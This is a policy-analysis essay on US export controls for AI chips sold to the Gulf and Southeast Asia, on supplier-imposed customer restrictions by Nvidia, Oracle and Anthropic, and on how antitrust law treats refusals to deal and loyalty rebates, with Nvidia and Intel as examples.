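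An ally's conduct in a war is a legitimate consideration. Country groups have always reflected alliances, and a government that depends on American protection has a strong reason not to pass American chips to China. But reliability in war is weak evidence of computer security. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE's partnership over Iran did not necessarily show it could keep a data center secure. The war has also made the buildings less safe, and two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE were hit in March 2026.

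The Trump family's financial ties to Abu Dhabi are more troubling. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported $263 million of income from the sale. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment fund, used a digital currency issued by World Liberty for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The July rule contains one sentence about MGX, in which BIS says it "intends to favorably review" applications for chips and servers involving the fund, but it gives no reason specific to MGX.

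The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives, and called the chip policy one of the administration's most significant achievements. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme", and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

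Nobody has shown that the World Liberty investment bought the rule. The UAE had wanted the chips since the Biden administration, and the war is enough to explain the timing. But Kessler's answer doesn't settle the question, because a president can favor a business partner even if his family never calls an agency head. A published security assessment of G42 and MGX that reached the same result on security grounds alone would answer critics better.

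### Humain's narrower promise

Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, made a similar promise and received the same number of chips. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Bloomberg in October 2025 that Humain had guaranteed US officials that it would not buy Huawei equipment (*Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 2025). The head of a Saudi AI investment fund had offered to divest from China altogether if the United States asked, according to TechChannel News' *US set to approve first advanced AI chip sales*.

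Three weeks after Amin's interview, Humain got its approval for 35,000 chips. Its plans have kept growing. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts announced in October are for an unnamed American customer.

But Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's new status, and Humain still depends on a license that BIS can revoke. Park doubts that links to China explain the difference, since both countries' links have drawn attention in Congress. She points to the UAE's closer defense relationship with the United States and to its compliance arrangements, which may be easier for Washington to assess. This suggests that cutting ties with Huawei was close to a minimum condition for buying the chips, and that better terms depended on other factors.

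Humain's pledge about Huawei equipment also leaves it free to use other Chinese technology. In September 2026 it announced an Arabic language model commissioned from MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). Buying a finished model may be harmless if Washington's concern is that chips will reach China, but the pledge was too narrow if Washington wants Gulf companies to build on American technology throughout. If MiniMax trained such a model on rented chips in a Saudi data center, the Remote Access Rule could apply regardless of the pledge.

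### The warning about Huawei's chips

By the time Amin made his promise, buying Huawei's AI chips was already legally risky. On 13 May 2025, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies everywhere about using advanced chips from designers with a head office or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. The headquarters test, which usually limits what Chinese companies can buy, here limits what others can buy from them.

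General Prohibition 10, a longstanding part of the EAR, forbids anyone to buy, use, finance, transport or service an item while knowing that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. In its guidance on Ascend chips, BIS reasoned that the chips are probably subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule. The designer would therefore have needed a license to send its design files to the foundry, and the foundry would have needed one to send back the finished chips. BIS considers it highly probable that someone failed to get a required license. Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so anyone who has read the guidance arguably has the required knowledge.

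A data center in Jakarta could therefore face penalties for switching on a Chinese chip, even if it had bought nothing from an American company. It could defend itself by showing that BIS had licensed both transfers, but if those licenses exist, Huawei and its foundry would have the paperwork. BIS makes one exception, for people who obtain a chip only to analyze or test it.

In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer and former Commerce Department official, traces this method to the war in Ukraine. He says BIS had mostly used the prohibition when companies reported their own violations. In 2022 it published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia, which put everyone who might refuel or repair them on notice. The May 2025 guidance did the same for a class of chips, but with less evidence about each item, because BIS could identify particular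 flights by particular aircraft but only presumes that each Ascend chip has an illegal history.

The presumption has some support, at least for the 910B, because TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside one. The broad reading that BIS officials have given industry groups is harder to defend. They said a company could violate the prohibition by supplying a part that someone else builds into a server with an Ascend chip, or by updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, since a company that sells a cooling fan for such a server arguably isn't using or servicing the chip. He asks BIS to publish its interpretation and reasoning.

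The Commerce Department's first announcement of the guidance said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within about a week, The Japan Times reports, the department replaced this with a reference to "the risks of using" Chinese chips, while Beijing complained that the warning undermined recent trade talks. The new wording is more accurate, because BIS had only presumed a violation, but the guidance still addresses people and companies "in the United States and abroad".

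The change did little to reassure Malaysia. On 19 May, a deputy minister announced that a national AI program would run on Huawei's Ascend chips, their first deployment outside China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, drew attention to the speech, and the deputy minister's office retracted the remarks about Huawei, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysia's wish to keep importing Nvidia's chips probably influenced the retraction more than the details of General Prohibition 10 did.

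### Whether the bargain works

The Malaysian retreat and G42's sales both show how much leverage the United States has while no other supplier can match Nvidia for training large models. Supporters of the Gulf deals also argue that American companies will lose these markets to China if Washington refuses to allow sales. Combs reports that Microsoft and Nvidia made this argument against the Biden administration's rules. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said his country was "not hedging" in its choice of technology, which was the assurance the American side had hoped for.

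The two arguments are in tension. If Huawei could offer G42 a good substitute, G42 would have had less reason to give up its Chinese equipment. If it couldn't, refusing to sell would have lost Nvidia a customer without giving China much business, at least in the short term. The market argument is stronger over a decade, since a country that builds its data centers and trains its engineers on American systems will find it expensive to switch.

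The UAE loses more with each condition it accepts. G42 gave up some equipment and an investment when it dropped a supplier. Becoming an American company could damage one of its main products, "sovereign" computing, which it sells to governments in the Middle East and Africa that want to keep control of their data. US courts can order American companies to hand over data held abroad, and Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the offer. The UAE has some means of resisting, because Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake both own shares in G42, and Emirati funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

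### Malaysia's promise to align

A government can also promise to enforce US restrictions itself. The United States and Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 26 October 2025. Its opening, published by The American Presidency Project, refers to "increased alignment" on economic security. A critical Malaysian blog, charleshector (2025), quotes Article 5.2 as requiring Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US". Applied to AI chips, that could require Malaysia to enforce US rules in its own data centers, including any changes the United States makes without consulting it.

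Most of the public argument concerned Article 5.1, on matching US trade restrictions against third countries. Azmin Ali, an opposition leader and former trade minister, called it the "most damaging clause" in the agreement and said it would force Malaysia to side with Washington in its conflicts. The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* reports that Zafrul Aziz, the trade minister at the time, replied that Malaysia would act only if necessary, under its own laws and on concerns that both countries shared. The trade ministry (MITI) likewise says in its guide to the agreement that the two governments must hold discussions before any action. If the blog quotes Article 5.2 correctly, these assurances soften it less, because the words "align with all" leave little room for discussion.

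The agreement has not taken effect. Malaysia had accepted it in exchange for a lower tariff, eventually 19 percent. On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose such tariffs under the emergency law he had used. The US then charged a temporary 10 percent on imports from all countries, so Malaysia's concessions would no longer have gained it a lower rate than others. Its new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the pact "null and void" on 15 March, according to The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling*.

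That was premature. The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) reported a few days later that Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington and that further negotiations might settle the matter. By 15 July, the pact was signed but still unratified, and Johari was promising to assess it and consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it, as The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reports.

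Washington may not need it for chips, because the November rule already gives Malaysia a strong reason to cooperate with American enforcement, and the trade ministry's response to the Megaspeed listing suggests Malaysia is willing to.

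## Rules set by suppliers themselves: Nvidia, Oracle and Anthropic

When BIS restricted rentals to Chinese companies in November 2026, Nvidia had already been limiting its customers for months. The Financial Times reported in July that Nvidia had cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half. According to Nair's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*, Nvidia drew up a "white list" of companies that had passed stricter checks and concentrated on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Its staff visited data centers, verified contracts and interviewed the people using the chips. More than half of its previous customers failed the first review, particularly neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Those that failed can reapply after making changes.

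Visits and interviews can reveal who actually uses the chips, which a share register can't. Nvidia's market power also lets it insist on them.

### The 51 percent rule

Over the summer, Nvidia also began telling cloud companies to limit their business with Chinese customers. The Financial Times reported on 3 November that at least 51 percent of a provider's services had to go to non-Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* adds that Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams passed on the requirement, apparently without any official document. The requirement applies worldwide, but only to new contracts.

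Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. In a statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, it said US policy encouraged cloud companies to "win business everywhere they can", which is closer to an argument against the reported rule than a defense of it. Two weeks later, CNBC reported a very similar limit. Its sources said Nvidia would not sell to customers who rented more than 50 percent of their chips to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*. Nvidia probably did impose a limit, but its customers may not all have heard the same version.

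The differences matter to a company trying to comply. CNBC describes a limit on the share of chips, while TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* describes a share of revenue. With a 49 percent limit, a provider with 5,000 B300 chips could rent 2,450 of them to Chinese customers if Nvidia counts chips, but only 2,124 if Nvidia counts revenue and Chinese customers pay 30 percent more per chip. The limit also seems to apply to the provider's whole business, so a provider could rent all 5,000 chips in Johor to Chinese companies if it rented another 5,205 elsewhere to other customers.

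For a large data center, Nvidia's limit allows many more chips than the government's does. The 2,450 B300s have a combined TPP of about 132 million, eleven times the threshold in section 744.24. The table's figures are for a provider with only one data center.

| B300s in the data center | Most for Chinese customers under Nvidia's reported rule | Most before section 744.24 requires a license |
|---|---|---|
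| 300 | 147 | 222 |
| 1,000 | 490 | 222 |
| 5,000 | 2,450 | 222 |

Nvidia's rule is the stricter of the two only for data centers with fewer than about 450 B300s. A percentage cap keeps a provider from depending mainly on Chinese clients, but it lets larger providers rent more computing power to them. The Chinese AI developer Moonshot has discussed renting 8,000 or more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Under the cap, a provider with 10,000 chips would have to refuse an order for 8,000, while one with 17,000 could accept it. The cap would move some Chinese customers from small clouds to large ones without reducing what they can rent.

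Nvidia's figure is close to the 50 percent test in BIS's new reading of the 2023 control. Nvidia may have known how officials were thinking, since the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department was overseeing and politically backing Nvidia's vetting of Asian customers. Or Nvidia may have thought that half was a natural threshold.

The cap mattered less once BIS announced its own rule on 16 November. Nvidia's sellers then reportedly began refusing any cloud with Chinese clients. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* reports that they appeared to be looking for new buyers for chips meant for those clouds. Reuters' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, FT reports* says that Nvidia itself halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and that Dell and Super Micro told their customers there about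 the halt. Much of the halt may be ordinary compliance, because most buyers in those countries now need a license. If it also covers American-owned buyers, who don't need one, Nvidia is being stricter than the law requires.

### Checking where the chips are

Nvidia has also begun to require location checks. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which the customer installs, monitors the condition of the chips, and Nvidia has developed a way to estimate their location from data the chips report and from network delays. In early November, Nvidia reportedly made enrollment a condition for Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that enrollment was otherwise voluntary and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

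On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, so that they could verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

Such checks could expose a buyer who ships servers on to China if the software is hard to fool and someone acts on what it finds. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedure. Location checks also miss rentals, as would the chip tracking that Congress is considering. The software covers a little over 100,000 data center chips so far, about as many as the Chinese internet company Tencent had planned to rent from Oracle alone.

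### Oracle cancels a lease

Oracle had agreed to a deal worth about $7 billion to give Tencent access to those chips for five years in several Southeast Asian data centers. On 4 November, the Financial Times reported that Oracle had canceled the deal after US officials raised concerns. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says* attributes the claim that officials raised concerns to two people familiar with the matter.

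The Financial Times had described renting chips outside China as legal, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026). Neither company disclosed which chips the lease covered. If they were all H100s, their combined TPP would have been about 1.6 billion, roughly 130 times the threshold that BIS announced 12 days after the report. Under the new rule, a deal of that size would almost certainly have needed a license. In early November, officials could rely only on persuasion, unless Tencent would have been the main user of one of the data centers.

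Oracle evidently wanted the business, since it had already signed the contract, which included a down payment of about $2.1 billion. But it also had good reason to listen to the officials, because it needs BIS's goodwill to put advanced chips in data centers abroad and to keep its exemption in the UAE. Pressure from Washington may not be the whole explanation, though. Officials from Guangdong, where Tencent is based, had visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips, so Tencent may have had less reason to fight for the lease.

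A supplier's refusal isn't purely a private choice when officials object to a particular deal and can make the supplier's other business harder. In effect, Tencent was subject to an unpublished rule. Oracle could have applied for a license under the November rule, and BIS would have had to decide, but officials who object informally don't have to give reasons or treat similar customers alike. ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly kept their large leases with American providers, and Oracle remained one of ByteDance's main suppliers in Asia. There may be a security reason for treating Tencent differently, but the public has no way to know.

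The officials' intervention is still defensible. The administration was already drafting the Remote Access Rule, and a lease of 100,000 chips could have undermined the rule before it took effect. Without a warning, Oracle might have started the service and then had until 17 February 2027 to get a license or stop, which is arguably harsher than an early warning. But officials should use informal pressure only while the government writes a rule, because customers can't comply with conditions they have never seen.

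Nvidia's white list is less clearly a supplier's own rule. Nvidia runs the checks, but the Financial Times reported that it had tightened them under pressure from Washington. A cloud company that fails them can ask Nvidia to look again, but it may not know whether the objection came from Nvidia or the Commerce Department.

### Anthropic's published ownership test

The terms of service of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, already prohibited use in China and some other places, but companies from those places could sign up through foreign subsidiaries. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies controlled through ownership from these unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) specifies that this includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in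 such regions.

BIS published the Affiliates Rule the same month with a similar ownership threshold. Anthropic's test is broader because the owners don't have to be on any list. Majority ownership is also only one example of the control that Anthropic prohibits, so a Beijing company with a minority stake and control of the board could bring a Singapore start-up under the ban. The BIS rule is stricter in one respect, because it applies at exactly 50 percent, not only above it.

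Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count indirect stakes. If a Shanghai company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a Singapore software firm, BIS's method would treat the Singapore firm as majority-owned. Anthropic probably would too, since its stated concern is control.

Anthropic justified its rule by saying that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their employees want. It also said these companies could use Claude to build products that end up serving the Chinese military, or for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

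The argument about compulsion explains why Anthropic looks at ownership rather than conduct, since even a subsidiary that follows the rules may have to obey its parent. The argument is less persuasive for a subsidiary that would use Claude only for harmless work, such as translating furniture catalogs. Distillation is a commercial threat as well as a security one. Anthropic warned that Chinese firms could use it to compete with "trusted technology companies headquartered in the United States and allied countries", a group that includes Anthropic.

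The security concern can still be sincere. Anthropic gave up potential customers, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could all be affected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. The US government took up the copying concern a year later, in a September 2026 advisory on training models on other models' outputs. But an ownership test is a weak defense against copying, because a company needs only accounts to copy a model, and it can open them through people or businesses with no visible Chinese owner.

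OpenAI's products are also unavailable within China (Free Malaysia Today, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025), and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu have developed their own models. A Singapore company that loses access to Claude can therefore switch to another model fairly easily. A cloud company that Nvidia rejects has no such substitute for Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia has a stronger duty than Anthropic to explain its decisions.

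### Why act before the law requires it

Nvidia's first restrictions look like a response to legal risk. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that its headquarters test applied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, and Nvidia's cuts to the white list became public in July. Nvidia also warned buyers that the Remote Access Security Act, which had passed only the House, could expose them and Nvidia to "legal action". A supplier that waits for such a law may already have sold chips to customers who can no longer use them as planned.

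The Megaspeed scandal can't explain those restrictions, because the New York Times report that set it off came out only at the end of October. The scandal probably does explain Nvidia's announcement of 30 November, the day before chief executive Jensen Huang answered questions from House committees in private. Nvidia expanded the location checks, created the post of chief compliance officer and endorsed legislation to authorize the remote access rules. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (quoted in KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

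Huang may well have changed his mind, but Nvidia also needed to persuade Congress that it could be trusted when several chip bills were close to passing. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having lobbied successfully against similar measures the year before (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Warren also attacked Nvidia's record of checking its customers. Huang had defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had counted all of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. Warren replied that some of those chips were now reportedly turning up in Shanghai. Investigators have not settled what happened, but the dispute shows that relying on a supplier's private inspections is a problem because outsiders can't check the count.

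### Who pays

Nvidia probably lost less from its restrictions than its customers did. The price of renting a B300 rose from $4.55 an hour in late 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, which suggests Nvidia could find other buyers for most of the chips it withheld. A neocloud that has borrowed money and built a data center for a Chinese client can't replace that client so easily. If its first customer is a Chinese company renting 1,000 chips, it has to rent at least 1,041 to non-Chinese customers to meet the 51 percent rule. One Singapore provider told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States, and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business".

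Since the BIS rule took effect, cloud providers in Asia that had counted on Chinese clients have been trying to sell their spare capacity to American buyers, according to Ronit Jain, whose company Liquid Compute tracks rental prices. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the B300 rental price fell by 7 percent, to $7.19, in the weeks after the end of October. The fall was modest, and prices had started to slip before BIS announced its rule, so the harm seems to be concentrated among providers with Chinese clients.

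The government and Nvidia each cause some of that harm, and a provider may not be able to tell which is responsible. In The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026), a cloud executive describes "sheer chaos" because nobody knows how to apply for the new licenses. Nvidia can't fix that, but it could publish its own conditions, including whether the 51 percent rule still applies and whether the percentage is based on chips or revenue. It could also give rejected customers written reasons and let someone outside its sales force hear their appeals.

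## Refusing or favoring customers because of a commercial rival

Three months before Anthropic published its rule on Chinese ownership, it restricted an American customer's access to Claude because of a tie to an American competitor. The customer, Windsurf, made a coding assistant that let programmers choose among several companies' AI models. In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor, was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude capacity it had been selling to Windsurf.

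Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and warned that many others would suffer, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the reports about OpenAI were the main reason for the cutoff, saying, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) adds that Kaplan wanted to save limited computing power for lasting partners.

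Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) points out that, as far as anyone publicly knew, Windsurf was still independent. The Affiliates Rule counts shares that a listed company already holds, whereas Anthropic acted on a purchase that had not happened. OpenAI's bid collapsed in July, reportedly in part because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that Google then hired Windsurf's leaders and paid a large fee to license the technology, and that Cognition, another AI coding company, took over the rest. Cognition announced that Windsurf again had full access to Claude.

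That restoration suggests that the tie to OpenAI mattered more than the shortage of computing power. Anthropic had fair reason to worry about the tie, since OpenAI would have learned how Windsurf's users worked with Claude and could have moved them to its own models at any time. But Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code, and stood to gain if Windsurf got worse. Because OpenAI did not yet own Windsurf, longer notice would have protected Anthropic nearly as well while giving Windsurf time to find capacity elsewhere.

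### When a seller may refuse

US antitrust law would probably not have helped Windsurf. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a seller with no purpose of creating or keeping a monopoly may choose its customers. Even a monopolist seldom has to help a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court rejected a claim that Verizon had broken antitrust law by giving rival phone companies poor access to its local network. The Court reasoned that forced sharing can weaken the incentive to invest and requires judges to set prices and terms, which they do badly.

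The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. The larger company ended the arrangement and refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales to hurt the smaller one without a convincing business reason. In *Trinko*, the Court said that case was at or near the outer boundary of liability.

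Like the Aspen company, Anthropic ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement. But the Aspen company had monopoly power, whereas programmers could switch from Claude to models from OpenAI or Google. Anthropic also had plausible business reasons for its decision.

European law places stricter duties on dominant companies. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids them to abuse their position, and in September 2026 the Commission adopted its first full guidelines on abuses that exclude competitors. A market share of 50 percent or more over a sustained period normally shows that a company is dominant, while a share below 40 percent generally suggests that it is not, according to National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026).

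If Anthropic were dominant, the Windsurf decision would look much riskier in Europe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) include, as an example of a restriction that may be abusive, disrupting supply to an existing customer that competes with the supplier and places ordinary orders.

The Commission uses a more demanding test for something that a company developed solely for its own use, under which a competitor can demand access only if it can't do without the product and a refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that competitor. A dominant developer that sold its model widely would therefore have a stronger duty to supply it than one that had kept its model to itself. This protects businesses that have built on a supplier's product, but it also gives a dominant company a reason not to start selling.

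### The complaints about Nvidia

Nvidia is far more exposed to these rules. Reuters' *EU watchdog probes potential Nvidia hardware bundling as it scrutinises Run:ai deal* (2024) put Nvidia's share at 84 percent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems run on. The complaint is that Nvidia punishes customers who also buy from its competitors.

The US Justice Department began investigating Nvidia in 2024. Officials were concerned that the company made it difficult to switch suppliers and penalized buyers who did not use its AI chips exclusively, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by Fortune (2024). One accusation was that Nvidia delayed these buyers' orders. Nvidia denied all the allegations and a report that it had received a subpoena. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ* explains that the department can also gather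 evidence with a civil investigative demand, and that issuing one doesn't mean it has opened a formal case.

In October 2026, the Justice Department was still investigating whether Nvidia had pressured customers, and whether it had unfairly offered more AI chips to those who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a chip start-up, in 2025 and hired its engineers. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that the department is also examining whether Nvidia chose that form of deal to avoid an antitrust review. Nvidia declined to comment on the October report. The department has not sued and may never do so.

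When chips are scarce, it is hard to prove that Nvidia delayed an order to punish a customer. If every customer is waiting, a late delivery to one that also buys from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, is weak evidence. Nvidia could have a good reason to serve another customer first, for example because that customer's data center is ready. Investigators would have to compare similar buyers with similar orders, or find messages that link the delay to the AMD purchase.

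In late 2024 the European Commission sent questionnaires asking Nvidia's customers whether Nvidia had offered them discounts for buying its software and hardware together. According to Silicon UK's *EU Probes Nvidia AI Chip Business Practices*, the Commission also asked whether contracts for GPUs required customers to buy networking equipment. By December 2026 the Commission had not publicly announced any charges resulting from these questions.

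France has investigated for longer. Officials raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing, and the competition authority later opened a case on Nvidia itself. In 2024 the authority warned that the industry depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Its head of investigations said in July 2026 that the inquiry was nearly finished (Stanciuc 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The investigators must then either issue formal objections, which Nvidia could answer before a final decision, or close the case, according to Reuters' *L'enquête de l'Autorité française de la concurrence sur Nvidia*. China has a separate antitrust case against the company.

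Several authorities are also examining Nvidia's acquisitions. In December 2024, the EU approved without conditions its purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently. Nvidia is still contesting the Commission's power to review that deal, because Run:ai's sales were below the usual threshold. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, expects a court ruling in December 2026. The ruling matters for Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because Hugging Face earns only about $150 million a year. Nvidia says that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips. If it didn't, Nvidia could favor its own chips where developers choose their models, without refusing to sell to anyone.

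### Deals that exclude a competitor

US courts are more willing to intervene when a seller refuses customers because they buy from someone else. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), an Ohio newspaper that reached almost every family in town rejected advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. The Supreme Court held that this was an attempt to monopolize. The newspaper could have refused advertisers for many other reasons, but not to destroy the station.

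Section 3 of the Clayton Act (1914) covers exclusive sales more directly. A seller may not condition a sale or discount on the buyer not using a competitor's goods if this may substantially lessen competition. The condition can be an informal understanding. The section covers only goods for use or resale in the United States, so it could apply to Nvidia chips sold to a data center in Texas, but not to chips for Johor or to rented computing power. The Sherman Act, an older and broader antitrust statute, can also apply to services.

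In *Tampa Electric* (1961), the Supreme Court explained how to judge whether an exclusive contract shuts out too much competition. A Florida power company had agreed to buy all the coal for one of its plants from a single supplier for 20 years. The Court identified the product and the area in which suppliers competed, then asked whether the contract closed a substantial share of that market to other suppliers. The share was less than 1 percent, so the contract was lawful despite its length. In the Microsoft case of 2001, a federal appeals court wrote that a violation usually requires closing off roughly 40 or 50 percent of the market, although a monopolist can break the law with less.

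Under this test, it would probably be lawful for Nvidia to demand exclusivity from customers who bought 5 percent of all AI chips. If it demanded the same from the few largest cloud companies, it could close off most of the market to rivals.

### What a 10 percent rebate can do

A seller can also exclude a competitor without forbidding customers to buy from it. Suppose a buyer needs 100 chips and has to get 70 from the market leader, perhaps because much of the buyer's software runs only on the leader's products. The list price is 100 per chip, and the leader offers a 10 percent rebate on the whole order if the buyer takes all 100 chips.

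With the rebate, the buyer pays the leader 9,000. If it takes only 70 chips from the leader, it loses the rebate and pays the leader 7,000. A competitor therefore has to supply the other 30 for no more than 2,000, or about 66.7 each. The leader has cut its price by a tenth, but the competitor has to charge a third less than the list price to match it.

Under the general formula in the Commission's guidelines, the price to match is the list price minus the total lost rebate divided by the number of units the competitor could realistically win. Here, that price is 100 − (1,000 ÷ 30), or about 66.7. The fewer units the competitor could win, the lower the price it has to match.

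| Chips the competitor could win | Price it has to offer per chip |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 50 | 80 |
| 30 | 66.7 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 |

A rebate only on chips beyond the first 70 would be a much smaller obstacle, since the competitor would only have to offer 90.

For ordinary rebates, the Commission compares the price a competitor must match with the leader's own costs. If each of the 30 chips costs the leader 60 in the long run, an equally efficient competitor can profitably sell at 66.7, so the rebate is lawful. If the leader would save more than 66.7 per chip by not making them, the Commission treats an equally efficient competitor as unable to compete for that customer. If 66.7 is more than that saving but less than the long-run cost per chip, the Commission needs evidence of a plan to exclude.

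But this rebate rewards a customer for buying everything from the leader, so if the leader is dominant, the rebate would be presumed to distort competition. The leader could try to rebut the presumption with the cost comparison, or by showing that its deals were brief or covered few customers. The presumption also applies to requirements to buy "most" of what a customer needs, and the guidelines cite a case in which 75 percent was enough.

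The Commission worries more about conditions based on a share of purchases than about fixed quantities. If a buyer's needs grow from 100 chips to 130, it can buy the extra 30 from a competitor and still keep a rebate for taking 100 from the leading supplier, but it would lose a rebate for taking 90 percent of its chips from that supplier.

This arithmetic wouldn't settle the main complaint about Nvidia, which concerns allocations and late deliveries more than discounts. The Commission accepts that it can't compare costs when nobody can reliably value an advantage in money. It then looks at the seller's market power, how much of the market the practice covers and how long it lasts. A threat of delay may also deter a buyer more than the loss of a discount, because AMD can lower its prices to offset a lost discount but can't speed up Nvidia's deliveries.

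### Intel's fifteen years in court

In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, largely for giving computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or nearly all of a type of processor from Intel. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the lower court had to examine Intel's argument that an equally efficient competitor could have matched the rebates. The lower court then found the Commission's analysis inadequate and annulled the decision on the rebates. The highest court upheld the annulment in October 2024.

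The lower court left in place the finding that Intel had paid manufacturers to delay or limit products containing AMD chips. That conduct is closer than the rebates to what Nvidia is accused of. An authority that could prove Nvidia deliberately penalized customers for buying AMD chips might not need to calculate anyone's costs.

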